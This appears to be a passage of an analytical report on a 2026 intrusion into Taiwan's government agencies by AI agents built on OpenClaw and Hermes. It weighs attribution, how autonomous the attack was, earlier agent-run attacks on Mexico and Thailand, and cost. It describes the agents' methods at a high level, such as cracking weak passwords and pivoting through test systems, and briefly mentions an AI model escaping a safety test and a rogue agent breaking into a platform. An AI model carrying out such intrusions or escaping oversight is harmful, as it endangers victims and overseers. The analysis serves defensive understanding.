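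The ministry's press release, as 謝 reports it, did not mention Dream, so we have to infer that the ministry and Dream were describing the same attack. The inference is strong because both describe a July attack on government agencies that used OpenClaw, and the ministry issued its release the morning after the Financial Times story. Focus Taiwan also treats them as one incident. OpenClaw is popular, so a second attack using it that month is possible, but then the ministry would have answered questions about one attack by describing another.

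### The ministry's statement of 13 August

謝 and Blanchard and Satter both summarise the statement. The ministry made these points:

- Its monitoring units detected an abnormal attack on government agencies in July.
- The National Institute of Cyber Security issued alerts from 20 July, while the government investigated and responded.
- The attack showed clear signs of coming from overseas.
- The hackers combined their own operations with help from AI agents such as OpenClaw.
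- The agents could quickly link several techniques and used backup and test systems as stepping stones, which made the attack fast, cheap and large.
- Investigators had finished examining the source, the methods and the scope of the impact, and the affected units had dealt with the attack.
- The government would keep checking for other possible routes of attack.

In both summaries, the ministry gives no figure for the damage and names no agency that the hackers attacked. It confirmed the outline of Dream's account but commented on almost none of the details.

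| Dream's account | The ministry's position |
|---|---|
| AI agents attacked government agencies in July | Confirms this |
| The tool used OpenClaw | Confirms this |
| The tool also used Hermes | Does not mention Hermes |
| The attack ran from 1 to 4 July in 12 waves | Gives only the month |
| Forgotten testing functions helped the agents get in | Describes something similar: backup and test systems as stepping stones |
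| The agents mapped 21 systems, cracked 85 accounts and took 2,564 records | Gives no figures |
| The agents scanned a nuclear safety agency, energy companies, suppliers and an email system | Names no organisation |
| The operator worked in Chinese | Says the attack came from overseas, names no country |
| The agents worked with little human direction | Says hackers combined their own operations with AI agents |

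The most important gap is that, in the published summaries, the ministry neither confirmed nor denied that the hackers took any data. It did imply that they got in, since they could hardly have used a system as a stepping stone without entering it.

Several reports give the impression that Taiwan's government confirmed Dream's figures, which it never mentioned. 三立新聞網 states in a photo caption that the ministry confirmed the news, then gives the 85 accounts and 2,500 records in the same sentence. Tenable similarly writes in the first point of its summary that the ministry confirmed an attack, then lists Dream's figures.

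The English versions of the statement also differ on what the human hackers did. Blanchard and Satter write that hackers combined "manual operations" with AI agents, while *Hackers used autonomous AI agents to attack Taiwan* uses the phrase "conventional operations". The Chinese phrase in 謝's report means "hacker operations", which is vaguer than either translation and less useful for judging how autonomous the attack was.

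The ministry had its own reasons to choose its words carefully, since a government that has just suffered an intrusion wants to look in control. "Handled" is reassuring but could mean anything from changing a few passwords to rebuilding a network. The ministry sensibly promised to keep looking for other routes of attack, which also suggests that officials were not certain they had found them all.

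### Who detected the attack first

The Financial Times credited Dream with detecting the intrusion first before the ministry had said that its own monitoring units found it, so the newspaper's reporters had no competing account to consider. A Taipei Times (2026) editorial repeated the claim on 21 August, eight days after the ministry's statement.

Both accounts could be right. A monitoring unit may have noticed a burst of strange logins without knowing that AI agents were behind them, and Dream may have been the first to find the agents' files. Without exact dates for Dream's notice and the ministry's detection, we can't tell which came first. The ministry didn't mention a tip from abroad, but that is only weak evidence that it didn't receive one, because governments often leave such help out of press releases.

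### The clues pointing to China

Attribution is a judgement about who carried out an attack, made with a stated degree of confidence. The public argument for a link to China is based on the language of the operator's files, the language of the stolen data and the choice of targets.

Mainland China uses Simplified Chinese characters, while Taiwan, Hong Kong and Macau use Traditional ones. Dream found Simplified Chinese in the operation's internal communications and Traditional Chinese in the data taken from Taiwan's government. According to the Central News Agency, Dream's researchers concluded that the operator was very probably connected to China.

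Only the Simplified Chinese text bears directly on the attacker. The Traditional Chinese text helps identify the victim, but any intruder who copied files from a Taiwanese ministry would have documents written in Traditional Chinese. The contrast between the two makes it unlikely that the Simplified text came from the government's own documents.

Tenable also considers the order of the targets consistent with what Chinese intelligence has sought in Taiwan before. The agents began with a government portal, then moved on to the nuclear safety agency and the energy sector. A government planning for a conflict would want to know how Taiwan's energy supply could fail.

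Blanchard and Satter report that Taiwan's National Security Bureau counted an average of 2.63 million Chinese cyberattacks a day on key infrastructure in 2025, and that the bureau said some coincided with military drills. That is about 30 a second, so most must have been automated probes rather than intrusions on the scale of the July attack. The count also comes from one side of the dispute. Even so, an investigator who knew only the victim of the July attack would reasonably consider China first.

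### Why the clues fall short of naming anyone

The language clue is good evidence that someone involved read Simplified Chinese. It is weaker evidence of where that person was, since Chinese speakers in Singapore and Malaysia also use Simplified characters and many mainland Chinese live abroad. It is no evidence of who employed them, because a military officer, a contractor, a criminal and a student in the same city would all write their notes in the same characters.

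It would also help to know who wrote the text. Tenable refers to communications by the operator, Paganini to communications tied to the hacking tool, and *Hackers used autonomous AI agents to attack Taiwan* to internal documents. People would probably have written in their own language, while the language of text written by the AI agents would have depended on the operator's instructions or perhaps on the model. A model usually replies in the language its user writes in, so the agents' notes would still be some evidence about the operator, though weaker than a person's own messages.

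AI models have made this kind of clue easier to fake. An attacker posing as Chinese once needed a fluent writer, because clumsy phrasing could expose the deception. A model can now write fluent Simplified Chinese for someone who can't read it. Investigators can still look for slips, such as an out-of-place idiom or keyboard setting. Dream may have done so, but the press reports describe only the contrast between the two scripts.

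The likelihood that the Chinese text was faked depends partly on how Dream got the files, because people plant false clues where they expect investigators to look. An operator who meant to keep the workspace private had little reason to disguise its language, and doing so would have made four days of work harder for anyone who didn't read Chinese. The disguise would make more sense if the operator left the files somewhere easy to find. Dream has not publicly explained where the files were, so outsiders can't properly weigh the two possibilities.

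Tenable's statement that the agents themselves chose when to expand into new sectors raises a different problem for the argument from targets. If they also chose the sectors, the order of targets reflects the judgement of an AI model at least as much as the interests of a state. If people selected the targets, as Surace believes, this problem does not arise, but the operation was less autonomous than Tenable's description suggests. Either way, nuclear and energy bodies would interest almost any intelligence service, as well as a criminal looking for a victim that could not tolerate a long shutdown.

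Investigators often have better clues than these, because they can compare an attacker's malware, servers and habits with those from earlier cases. A rare piece of code in two attacks can tie them to the same group. But the July operator used frameworks that anyone can download. Tenable compared the operation with two others, with no known relationship among the three, and found very similar levels of skill. It concluded that the shared tools had produced the similarity, so a match in methods would not identify the July operator. An attacker's working hours, another traditional clue, are also less useful when agents can run all night.

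### From "Chinese-language operator" to "China launched"

Dream described a Chinese-language operator but did not link the campaign to a state or a named group, Lagonsin reports. The experts in *Hackers used autonomous AI agents to attack Taiwan* thought a link to China was highly probable but left open whether the instigator was "public or private".

Some other outlets went further. CPO Magazine's *Autonomous AI Cyber Attack on Taiwan Linked to Suspected Chinese Hackers* notes that nobody had made a formal attribution, but says the evidence points to hackers probably based in China. TechRadar's summary begins "China launched", which implies that the Chinese government was responsible. The language of some files is not enough to establish that. SC Media was more careful and reported that many people suspected China but that Taiwan had not confirmed which country was responsible.

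Taiwan's silence about which country was responsible is a little surprising, because its government often accuses China of cyberattacks, as the National Security Bureau did in January. The ministry also said that it had fully investigated the source of the July attack, so it may know more than that it came from "overseas". Perhaps its evidence was too weak to name a country, or it preferred to leave an accusation to the security services. It probably traced the attack overseas using technical signs such as the internet addresses of the attacking machines, which may not show where the hackers were, because hackers can rent machines in other countries.

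### Tenable's three explanations

Tenable thinks the most likely culprit is a contractor close to the state or a "patriotic hacker", someone who attacks a country's rivals out of nationalism and without orders. It ranks a state-sponsored operation a close second and says this cannot be excluded. It considers a false flag, in which someone else planted clues pointing to China, the least likely of the three.

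The first two explanations are hard to tell apart from outside. The agents' logs could look identical whether a state gave a contractor a list of targets or bought stolen data afterwards from a hacker who had chosen the victim independently. Payment records, orders or messages between the hacker and an official would distinguish them, but none of the reports describes any in the archive. Tenable ranks the explanations and calls one a "close" second, but gives no probabilities.

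The ranking seems plausible. The July operator relied on free software and familiar techniques, which a small private team could manage. The hacker whom Unit 42 described, and judged with moderate confidence to be working from Zhuhai in southern China, had built comparable tools alone. This evidence weakens the assumption that only a state could have mounted the July attack. But it doesn't count much against a state, because an intelligence service can download free software too, and may prefer it because it gives investigators so little to trace.

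Tenable's list also leaves out a simpler possibility, a Chinese-speaking criminal or hobbyist with no political motive. Criminals can sell personnel records and working login details. The scans of nuclear and energy organizations make espionage look more likely, but they are weaker evidence of the operator's motive if the agents picked those targets themselves.

Chinese authorities had not replied to the Financial Times when it published its report, according to the Central News Agency. China's Taiwan Affairs Office did not immediately respond to Reuters. CNN asked that office, the foreign ministry and the internet regulator for comment, and its article includes no reply from any of them. Beijing often doesn't answer reporters before their deadlines, so the lack of a reply doesn't amount to an admission or a denial.

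### Whether anyone else has examined the archive

In mid-August, Dream was the only organisation to have published an analysis of the archive, according to Tenable, and no other security company had corroborated a link to a particular Chinese state body. Tenable based its assessment on Dream's analysis, and the Taipei Times editorial of 21 August also relied on Dream's researchers for the language clue. The August coverage names no outside expert who had inspected the files.

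Dream has legitimate reasons for not publishing the archive or the attack scripts. The archive contains stolen government data, which probably includes employees' personal details, and any passwords or system secrets the government had not yet changed would help another intruder. The scripts could also help other hackers. Dream sells protection against such attacks and would gain from an alarming account, but a company without that interest would also have had to withhold much of this material.

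These reasons don't rule out a private review. The archive is only 160 megabytes, so Dream could send it in minutes to a competing security company, which could check the main counts under a confidentiality agreement without publishing any names. Dream could also release a timeline of the operator's instructions, redacted carefully enough to expose no government secrets.

Taiwan's National Institute of Cyber Security can look up the 85 accounts in the government's login records, and the justice ministry can check the 2,564 records against its files. They could publish the totals without identifying any employee and without Dream's permission.

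## How autonomous the attack was, and whether it was the first

According to headlines in August, AI agents had carried out the July attack on their own, and it was the first such attack on a government. Both claims depend partly on what counts as autonomous. Agents can do all the hacking in an operation that people planned, and whether an earlier attack counts as a predecessor depends on how much its human operators helped.

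### The case for full autonomy

Dream's Amir Becker compared the tool to a human team that looks for new techniques when something blocks its way. "It's an attacker that strategizes, learns, and adjusts on its own," he said in *Hackers used autonomous AI agents to attack Taiwan*. Paganini reports that Becker had never seen this level of autonomy directed at a government.

Kenny Huang chairs the Taiwan Network Information Center, which manages Taiwan's internet domain names. In the same CNN report, Huang said the attack was probably the first disclosed fully automated attack against a government. Huang also said that AI had previously automated only parts of a human hacker's work but now had the main role in cybersecurity.

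The best argument for this view is the work the agents did after the attack began. In an ordinary intrusion, a person reads the result of each step and decides what to try next, which takes skill and accounts for most of the time spent. By Dream's account, the agents did this themselves. They decided to follow a link to the developer documents, discarded false findings, and looked for other methods when a route failed. If a hacker had briefed a team of people once and they had then done all this, we would say that the team broke in.

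Becker's company has the files, but CNN doesn't report that Huang had seen them. Huang's view is therefore an informed reading of Dream's account and doesn't independently confirm what the agents did.

Dream wrote of a "near-autonomous attack", according to CyberScoop, which is a more careful term than many of the headlines used. It added that a system this capable takes more work than running a model. Someone had to adjust it to the task, coordinate the agents and tune how it made decisions.

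SecureWorld called the attack the "First Confirmed Fully Autonomous AI Cyberattack on a Government" in its headline. "Confirmed" is misleading, because the ministry confirmed that the attack happened and involved AI agents, but not that the agents worked alone.

### What the sceptics dispute

The ministry called the attack "hybrid", meaning that hackers combined their own operations with AI agents. This description deserves weight because it is the only one from an organisation with access to evidence from the victims' side. But "hybrid" would be accurate whether a person typed commands for ten minutes or people did most of the hacking.

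It is also unclear how the ministry could tell the two apart. A person and an agent can run the same program and leave the same records on a server. Speed is one clue, which Anthropic used when it investigated the misuse of Claude in 2025. It saw several operations per second over long periods and concluded that a person could not have been directing each one. Slow activity is harder to interpret because an agent waiting for a server can look like a person thinking.

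Cris Thomas, a security advocate at the code security company Semgrep, warned against exaggerating what agents can do. "There's still a human in there somewhere," Thomas told Blanchard and Satter, because somebody had to choose whom to attack, set an objective and instruct the tool. But Thomas also said the attack showed how quickly hackers with AI could reach their targets.

Thomas's point is about how the attack must have started. The same could be said of almost any attack that hackers launch with agents, because an agent does nothing without a goal. Becker was talking about how much the operator did afterwards. Thomas's point doesn't help us work that out, so the two could both be right.

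The Next Web's *Taiwan says AI agents helped hack its government in four days* quotes the same remark and concludes that the AI was "an accelerant rather than a replacement". This doesn't fit Dream's account of the cracked passwords, which the agents found and then tried on other systems. The agents didn't replace the person who would have ordered that work, but they did replace the people who would have done it. "Accelerant" would be accurate if people had done the hacking and used AI to speed it up.

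Tenable called the attack "near-autonomous", a term it took from Kevin Surace of TokenCore, who contrasted it with "completely independent". Tenable argues that earlier attackers typically used AI for one step, such as writing scam emails, while a person directed the whole operation. In July, the agents carried out a continuous, largely self-directed sequence of steps. Tenable doesn't say how much human involvement "near" allows, but the term leaves room for some.

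Some of this dispute is only about definitions. Axios' *The age of AI-powered cyberattacks is here* (2025) defined a fully autonomous cyberattack as one in which agents execute an entire operation "with minimal human input". Experts had been warning that such attacks were 12 to 18 months away. Axios' definition allows an operator to choose the victim and start the tool, so the July attack could qualify. Thomas's standard is much stricter, and only an AI attack that nobody intended would clearly meet it. The Record's *Hackers used autonomous AI agent to spy on Thailand's finance ministry* recounts a similar case, in which a "rogue" OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face, a platform for developing AI.

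### Who made which decision

Much of the disagreement disappears if we consider each main decision separately. Diana Kelley of Noma Security did this briefly when she told SecureWorld that people "appear to have selected the initial targets and objectives" and could then delegate much of the campaign.

| Decision | Who probably made it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the victim | People | Surace, Kelley and Thomas all think so, but nobody has published an instruction that names Taiwan |
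| Setting the goal | People | The same three experts, but nobody has published the goal |
| Building the system | People | Dream's description of the work it took |
| Picking each step | Mostly the agents | Dream's reading of the files, without a public list of the operator's instructions |
| Widening the targets | Unclear | Tenable credits the agents with the timing, and Surace says people selected the targets |

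An agent can choose the victim of an attack, though Thomas treats this as something a person had to do. In a May 2026 case that Unit 42 investigated, an agent compared kinds of software and picked which machines to attack. The operator of the July attack could likewise have told the agents to find a poorly protected government. That seems unlikely, because the agents began with one particular portal, and Dream describes a system that someone had carefully adjusted to its task.

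How much the agents decided for themselves depends partly on how their goal was worded. "Get into this government's systems and see what is there" would leave them much more to decide than "Copy the justice ministry's staff records." Dream says it recovered the complete workspace, so it may well have the wording.

**Building the system.** The best supported answer in the table is that people did a lot of work in advance. Dream volunteered this even though it had a reason to present the attack as autonomous. The admission also makes the tool sound more sophisticated, which suits a company selling protection against it. But the basic point is hard to doubt, because Hermes and OpenClaw are general-purpose frameworks, and somebody had to turn them into a tool for breaking into governments.

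According to CyberScoop, Dream wrote that the tool could change its approach partway through the attack without a person's help. This describes what the tool could do, and doesn't rule out that the operator sometimes stepped in.

Such involvement could easily escape notice. In one example from Anthropic's 2025 report, Claude worked for one to four hours, and the human operator then spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the next stage. There were 11 gaps between the 12 attack waves in July. By a rough calculation, an operator who spent ten minutes on a review in each gap could have approved every wave after the first with 110 minutes of work over four days.

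None of the reports establishes who decided to copy the personnel records. In the 2025 campaign, people made the final decision about which data to take.

Dream wrote that "the attacker" went beyond its primary targets and scanned the nuclear safety agency and the others. "The attacker" could mean the operator or the tool, since Becker uses the same word for the tool. Tenable writes that the agents chose when to expand into new sectors, but this doesn't establish that they chose which sectors. The operator may have supplied a list in advance, which the agents turned to after finishing with the first systems.

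The decision to scan a nuclear safety agency is the one it would be most useful to know more about. A person who ordered the scan would presumably have thought about the risk of provoking a government. If the agents added the agency themselves, the operator may have taken that risk without knowing it.

On the available evidence, people chose the attack's purpose and supplied its tools, and the agents did most of the hacking. "Near-autonomous" is a fair description. The attack may have been "fully autonomous", in the sense that nobody stepped in after it started, but confirming that would require the operator's instructions.

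### The claim of a first

Outlets differed on whether the attack was the first of its kind. CyberScoop called it the first publicly known case of an autonomous AI hack of a government target. Paganini quotes the Financial Times as calling it a "first-of-a-kind breach", and TechRadar used "world-first" in its headline. Lagonsin was the most cautious, calling it "one of the first documented cases" of autonomous agents breaching a government on this scale.

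The attack was at most the first of its kind against a government, because attackers had already used AI agents against other targets. Tenable describes an attacker called JADEPUFFER, whose AI agent broke into an organisation's systems and moved on to database extortion. Tenable was tracking JADEPUFFER before Dream published its account.

Even with that limit, there are at least three earlier or overlapping cases, and a fourth in which an agent chose its own targets. The attackers succeeded in two of these cases, with people closely involved. Agents had more freedom in the others but, as far as anyone has shown, stole nothing.

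### Successful attacks with people in charge

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected the campaign it described that November. It attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which used Claude against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins and, in the ten days after detecting the campaign, banned the accounts it identified.

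Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the hands-on hacking. People chose the targets and had to approve the move from looking for weaknesses to exploiting them, the use of stolen login details on other systems, and the final selection of data. Claude sometimes reported login details that didn't work or presented public information as an important discovery, so people had good reason to keep checking its work.

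Anthropic called this the first documented case of AI agents gaining access to confirmed high-value targets, and said those targets included government agencies. If that is right, AI agents had broken into a government more than nine months before the attack on Taiwan. Anthropic did not name the agencies, which makes its account harder to check than Dream's. But Anthropic ran the model, so it could see the hackers' requests directly.

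Nobody has published a figure for the July attack comparable to the 80 to 90%. The agents may have done more of the work in July, but the clearest reported difference is in human approval. Anthropic describes several points at which people had to agree before Claude could continue, and the reports on the July attack mention none.

In the next case, according to Trend Micro's *Vibe Hacking*, a Spanish-speaking individual or group broke into six Mexican government bodies between 27 December 2025 and 4 January 2026 with the help of an AI agent that also ran on Claude. Trend Micro had found the conversations with the agent on a server the hackers had left unprotected.

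The agent helped at every stage, from the first break-in to copying databases, but the hackers used it mainly as an assistant. They watched it, and interrupted and corrected it when it went in the wrong direction, which was much closer supervision than the approvals in Anthropic's case. In some cases they got the data they wanted. Trend Micro saw other attacks fail, in Mexico or in a similar campaign it was tracking in Brazil, because the victims had secured their networks well and the agent found no way to move further in.

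Gambit Security, another security company, investigated what appears to be the same campaign over a longer period. It counted nine victim agencies between December and mid-February, according to Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government*. They included the federal tax authority and the national electoral institute, according to Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026). Gambit's researchers did not think a foreign government was behind the campaign.

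The thefts in Mexico were far larger than the one in Taiwan. Live Science quotes a figure of 195 million identities and tax records, about 76,000 times the 2,564 personnel records taken in Taiwan in July. The larger figure exceeds Mexico's population, so it must include duplicates or entries for companies and people who have died. Even if most of the entries were duplicates, a closely supervised agent would still have helped cause far more damage than the more independent ones in Taiwan, so a more autonomous attack isn't necessarily a more harmful one.

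The Mexican case also weakens the claim in TechRadar's headline that Taiwan suffered the first "end-to-end" AI attack. Six months earlier, an agent had worked on government intrusions from beginning to end. The claim holds only if "end-to-end" means that the agents worked without the supervision that hackers provided in the Mexican case.

### Agents with more freedom

The case closest to the July attack was in Thailand. In *Thailand's Ministry of Finance Targeted With Hermes AI Agent Running Unattended* (2026), Hunt.io, a company that tracks hackers' servers, and the security researcher Bob Diachenko describe hundreds of files that an operator left exposed online between 9 and 13 July. The files showed that the operator had got into several of the ministry's systems and had set Hermes, one of the two frameworks used against Taiwan, to run without waiting for a person's approval.

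The agent explored the ministry's network, searched files and looked for ways to gain more control over the machines it had reached. Hunt.io and Diachenko could not determine how the operator first got in, so a person may have done that part. The operator also told the agent to go through a directory that contained personnel records. There was no evidence that any of the files had left the network.

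The research appeared in July, a few weeks before Dream's post. The Record wrote at the time that hackers had used an autonomous AI agent to spy on the ministry, so CyberScoop's description of the Taiwan attack as the "first publicly known case of an autonomous AI hack hitting a government target" looks doubtful. The Thai operation may also have started before the Taiwan attack, since Hunt.io traced its preparations to the middle or end of June. But the agent's logs came from files captured on 9 and 13 July, and it is not clear when the agent began work.

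There are two good reasons to treat the Thai case as weaker evidence of autonomy. First, the researchers describe only five files of agent activity in detail, while Dream describes 12 attack waves. Second, an agent that can run commands without approval does not necessarily plan the attack, since it can work unattended for hours on a narrow task that a person has given it. The Thai ministry had not acknowledged the incident when The Record published its article.

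The agent in Unit 42's case was more autonomous in one respect, because it chose its own targets. The lone operator in Zhuhai gave a Hermes agent a task on 7 May 2026. The agent tried and failed to break into machines running one kind of software. It then compared ten families of products, chose a different one and found more than 25,000 possible targets in China. It sampled about 100 of these and probed roughly 40. Three were running vulnerable versions, but the agent couldn't get into any of them.

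UT Austin RSOC's *An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own* says that the operator sent one instruction "and walked away". Unit 42 says only that it could not recover any instructions after the first, which leaves open whether the operator sent more.

Unit 42 found no successful break-in by the agent acting alone. The operator had much more success in separate manual attacks, taking data from three organisations and running commands on 11 machines. They also attacked a Malaysian government body over several days.

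Despite this, Unit 42 concluded that the agent's workflow showed a "functional, end-to-end autonomous offensive capability". That seems too generous for attacks that all stopped before breaking in. Unit 42 argues more convincingly that the attacks only narrowly failed, because particular settings on the targets stopped them and less carefully configured machines would have been vulnerable. The July attack is consistent with this, since Taiwan's agencies had weak passwords and forgotten testing functions, and by Dream's account the agents did get in.

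### Which "first" survives

The July attack appears to be the first publicly documented case in which AI agents carried out an intrusion into a government, from mapping its systems to stealing data, apparently without a person approving each stage. In the case Anthropic reported, the hackers had to give approval at several points, and in the Mexican case they corrected their agent as it worked. In Thailand, nobody knows who or what made the first break-in, and there is no sign of stolen data. The agent in the Unit 42 case did not manage to break in.

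The weakest part of this claim is "without a person approving each stage". Only Dream has examined the relevant files, and the ministry's word "hybrid" may mean that people did more than Dream's account suggests. If a timeline of the operator's instructions showed an approval between waves, the July attack would look much like the 2025 campaign, except that its victim was one government instead of about 30 organisations, and there would be little support for calling it the first.

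The claim is also about how the hacking was organised, not its techniques. Tenable calls such attackers' methods "additive, not transformative", because the agents sped up familiar ways of breaking in and ran many at once.

Trey Ford of Bugcrowd told SecureWorld that the attack on Taiwan was not the first AI-driven attack on a government, only "the first one we've heard about". If "AI-driven" covers the campaigns that used Claude, Ford is right that it was not the first, but it was not the first publicly known one either, because Anthropic had disclosed attacks on government agencies nine months earlier. Ford's larger point about undiscovered attacks is still persuasive.

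Tenable agrees with Ford and cites seven incidents it has been tracking. This is weak support, since the list includes an AI model that escaped from a safety test, and Tenable describes no other agent-run attack on a government. The way researchers found the known cases is better evidence. Trend Micro and Hunt.io both found servers that hackers had left open. In Unit 42's case, the agent accidentally exposed its operator's files while carrying out a command. CyberScoop writes that Dream discovered the July operation through an online archive, which suggests that its operator may have been careless too. An operator who protected their files better could have run a similar attack earlier, with much less chance of researchers learning that agents were involved.

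## Taiwan's response and Dream's claim that attacks have become cheap, August to December 2026

Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs included important details in its monthly cybersecurity report for July 2026 (*資通安全網路月報*) that it left out of its 13 August statement. The ministry wrote in the report that hackers had used open-source AI agents, including OpenClaw and Hermes, against government websites. It also wrote that hackers had broken into a cloud service and that data had leaked. The report gives no exact publication date, but it mentions a guide released on 31 July, so it came out on or after that day.

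The bulletin matches Dream's account on the month, the targets and both frameworks, though it doesn't mention Dream or give the dates of the intrusion. It therefore supports Dream's claims that the hackers used Hermes and took data. Officials had not previously named Hermes, and the published summaries of the ministry's statement didn't make clear whether any data was taken. The ministry still did not say how many records the hackers took or name any agency.

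The weaknesses listed in the ministry's bulletin are harder to reconcile with Dream's account. The ministry lists SQL injection and two kinds of fault that let a visitor obtain files the website should keep private. Dream didn't report that the agents broke in through any of these, and the agents dismissed one suspected SQL injection as a false alarm. The ministry was summarising a month, so it may have been describing several attacks together. Its investigators may instead have found break-ins that the agents' files didn't record, in which case Dream's archive is less complete than the company believes.

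### Orders to government agencies

Focus Taiwan reports that the ministry responded to the attack with protective guidelines and closer monitoring. A more specific order followed in an alert that a Taiwanese university passed on to its staff on 31 August. The alert, the National Information Sharing and Analysis Center's *In response to emerging AI cybersecurity threats and cybersecurity incidents* (2026), gave all agencies one month to do three things:

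- shut down systems and websites they no longer needed
- move test and backup systems off the public internet
- isolate or plan to replace old equipment that could no longer receive security updates.

The centre wrote that it was responding to AI threats and recent incidents, but the alert doesn't name the July attack. The second instruction does fit the ministry's finding that the hackers used backup and test systems to reach other systems.

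An agency could follow all three instructions and still be open to much of what the agents did in July. An employee portal in daily use would stay online with its weak passwords, and the connected systems would still accept its logins without a second check. Adding that check helps only if programmers build it properly. The ministry's July bulletin describes a separate case in which an attacker got past both the password and the second check on an agency's website because the site handled them incorrectly.

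The government had found similar faults shortly before the attack. According to the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *Cybersecurity Monthly Report (June 2026)*, testers in a defence exercise that month discovered agency websites that let people download files without logging in, and got into websites run by contractors by guessing the administrators' passwords. The ministry didn't publish this until July, so other agencies had little or no time to learn from it before the attack began.

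The ministry's senior officials met on 18 August, five days after the statement. The published minutes, *第27次主管會議紀錄* (2026), don't mention the July attack, but they omit the discussion items and the minister's instructions, so the officials may well have discussed it. The minutes do record that a national cybersecurity taskforce met on 9 July to consider threats from the most advanced AI models. That was five days after the last attack wave and 11 days before the alerts began. The minutes don't show whether anyone at the taskforce meeting knew about the intrusion.

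At the taskforce meeting, Vice Premier Cheng instructed the government to use AI in its defences, according to the June report. The ministry also promised guidelines that would require organisations to fix vulnerabilities quickly or find another way to block them.

The minutes also describe joint security audits of suppliers, which the July agents scanned for weaknesses. In May, 121 agencies authorised the audits of 15 major information technology companies, and inspectors had visited nine by the end of July. Without joint audits, a company with many government customers might face a separate inspection from each. The programme began before the attack, but it covers a route into government that the 31 August alert doesn't address.

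### Questions from legislators and the press

In March, well before the attack, members of the legislature's Transportation Committee questioned Lin Yi-jing, the minister of digital affairs, about the security of OpenClaw and similar agents. The Taipei Times reported that the ministry would watch how the agents developed before deciding whether to bring them into government systems. This was a sensible approach to the government's own use of agents, but it did not address attackers, who can run OpenClaw even if the government bans it from every office.

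The Taipei Times editorial of 21 August criticised Taiwan's defences in general terms. It called for stronger laws, several layers of protection, backup systems and faster intelligence sharing with friendly countries. It also contrasted the government's AI ambitions, including plans to invest more than NT$1.5 trillion (about US$47 billion) by 2040, with the urgent need to improve security.

The editorial didn't address why employees could choose guessable passwords, or why the alerts began 16 days after the last attack wave. Officials would have found those questions harder to answer than a call for more resilience. The newspaper also repeated the argument that AI could make attacks much cheaper and defence harder, but gave no figures.

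### What the July attack cost

Dream argues that competent attacks have become much cheaper, but defence has not. Lagonsin quotes Amir Becker as saying of earlier operations against national infrastructure, "You needed a sophisticated team, a budget, and months of work." The July operation lasted four days, and Becker said that anyone could obtain its components. The ministry agreed that agents had made the attack cheaper, but neither it nor Dream gave figures.

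Dream has not disclosed the operator's budget or the number of people involved, so outsiders cannot calculate the cost. The comparison between four days and several months is also misleading, because the four days cover only the time the agents were running, whereas the months would include planning and preparation. Dream itself says that someone had to adapt the July tool to its task and tune how it made decisions, which could have taken one skilled person a week or a small team half a year.

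The saving in labour during the attack is easier to believe. Eight agents running without a break for four days would have worked for 768 hours, or about 19 working weeks of 40 hours. That is an upper limit, since fewer than eight may have run at times. An hour of an agent's work also isn't equal to an hour of a person's. But the agents needed only computing power, while people would have had to be paid to do the same searching and testing. The cost of the computing depends on the model, which Dream didn't identify.

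The operator also has to build the tool only once. If it works against another government with few changes, a second attack costs little more than the computing and some supervision. Dream's argument that attacks have become cheap is therefore more convincing for any later attacks than for the one it investigated.

Taiwan's own mistakes also made the attack cheaper. People can guess weak passwords without AI, so a human team might also have got into these systems fairly cheaply. We would need to know what such a team would have spent on the same targets to measure how much the agents saved. The July attack shows that agents can exploit a poorly protected network quickly, but not that they would be cheap to use against a well protected one.

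### Prices, models and the volume of attacks

Evidence from other hackers gives a better idea of costs. None of the attacks described below is known to involve the July operator.

TeamT5, a Taiwanese research firm, found that hacking groups affiliated with the Chinese state had more than doubled their attacks since they began handing routine tasks to AI. NDTV's *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say*, a syndicated report, gives neither the original number of attacks nor the period of the increase. If the groups' staff and budgets stayed the same, the average attack would now cost at most about half as much as before, a large saving but well short of a collapse in cost. If the groups hired more people, AI explains less of the increase.

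In most of TeamT5's examples, AI helped with parts of an attack. One group used DeepSeek to collect 1,000 internet addresses and map a company's websites, and another used a Chinese model in an attack on a Taiwanese company's email system. A third had Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, move between systems inside a Taiwanese technology company. These examples suggest that experienced groups can save effort without running anything as elaborate as the July tool.

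The researchers had recorded no incidents involving Kimi K3, a more powerful Chinese model from Moonshot, and believed that it cost too much for hackers to run. Attacks may therefore be cheap partly because attackers settle for weaker models. They will have less reason to do so if powerful models become cheaper.

According to the same report, a start-up of about ten employees charged 300,000 to 500,000 yuan ($44,500 to $74,000) for its hacking tools, and at least four hacking groups bought them. The July operator's two frameworks were free, but turning them into a weapon took work that the start-up's customers would have paid it to do. An intelligence service could easily afford either. A lone hacker with more time than money would gain the most from free frameworks, which supports Becker's point that people are no longer the main limit.

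Hunt.io, which had reported the attack on Thailand's finance ministry, described another Chinese-speaking operator on 3 September. *Chinese-Speaking Operator Uses AI Agents to Target Government and Education Systems* (2026) traced a campaign across six countries and nearly a dozen sectors. The operator divided the work among specialised agents and could switch between Claude, DeepSeek and the Chinese model Qwen. Targets included the historical archives of the Kuomintang, one of Taiwan's main political parties, but Hunt.io did not list the archives among the confirmed break-ins.

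All three confirmed break-ins were in mainland China. In the most serious, the operator got into a Beijing district government's systems and obtained administrative and health records. The location of these targets is another reason not to treat a Chinese-speaking operator as an agent of the Chinese state.

The agents also wasted effort during the campaign. One reported a success without good evidence, and the others treated it as fact. More than 27 follow-up tests failed, yet the framework kept assigning work based on the mistake. A human team would probably have given up much sooner. Such errors add little expense when agents are cheap to run, but each pointless test gives the victim another chance to notice the attack. The July tool's repeated checks were meant to prevent this problem, and the cost of building them is part of what Dream's comparison leaves out.

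Hunt.io concluded that the agents had made the campaign faster and broader, but that the confirmed break-ins still depended on familiar weaknesses such as stolen passwords and unpatched software. The operator also used custom malware, so the campaign required more than free components and a model.

Taiwan's government agencies reported 187 incidents in June and 145 in July. Exercises accounted for 104 and 62 of these, leaving 83 in each month. We might expect this number to rise if attacks had suddenly become much cheaper, but the lack of an increase is only weak evidence against Dream's claim. A break-in affecting many systems may count as a single incident, agencies can't report attacks they haven't noticed, and two months are too short a period to establish a trend.

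### The breaches of autumn 2026

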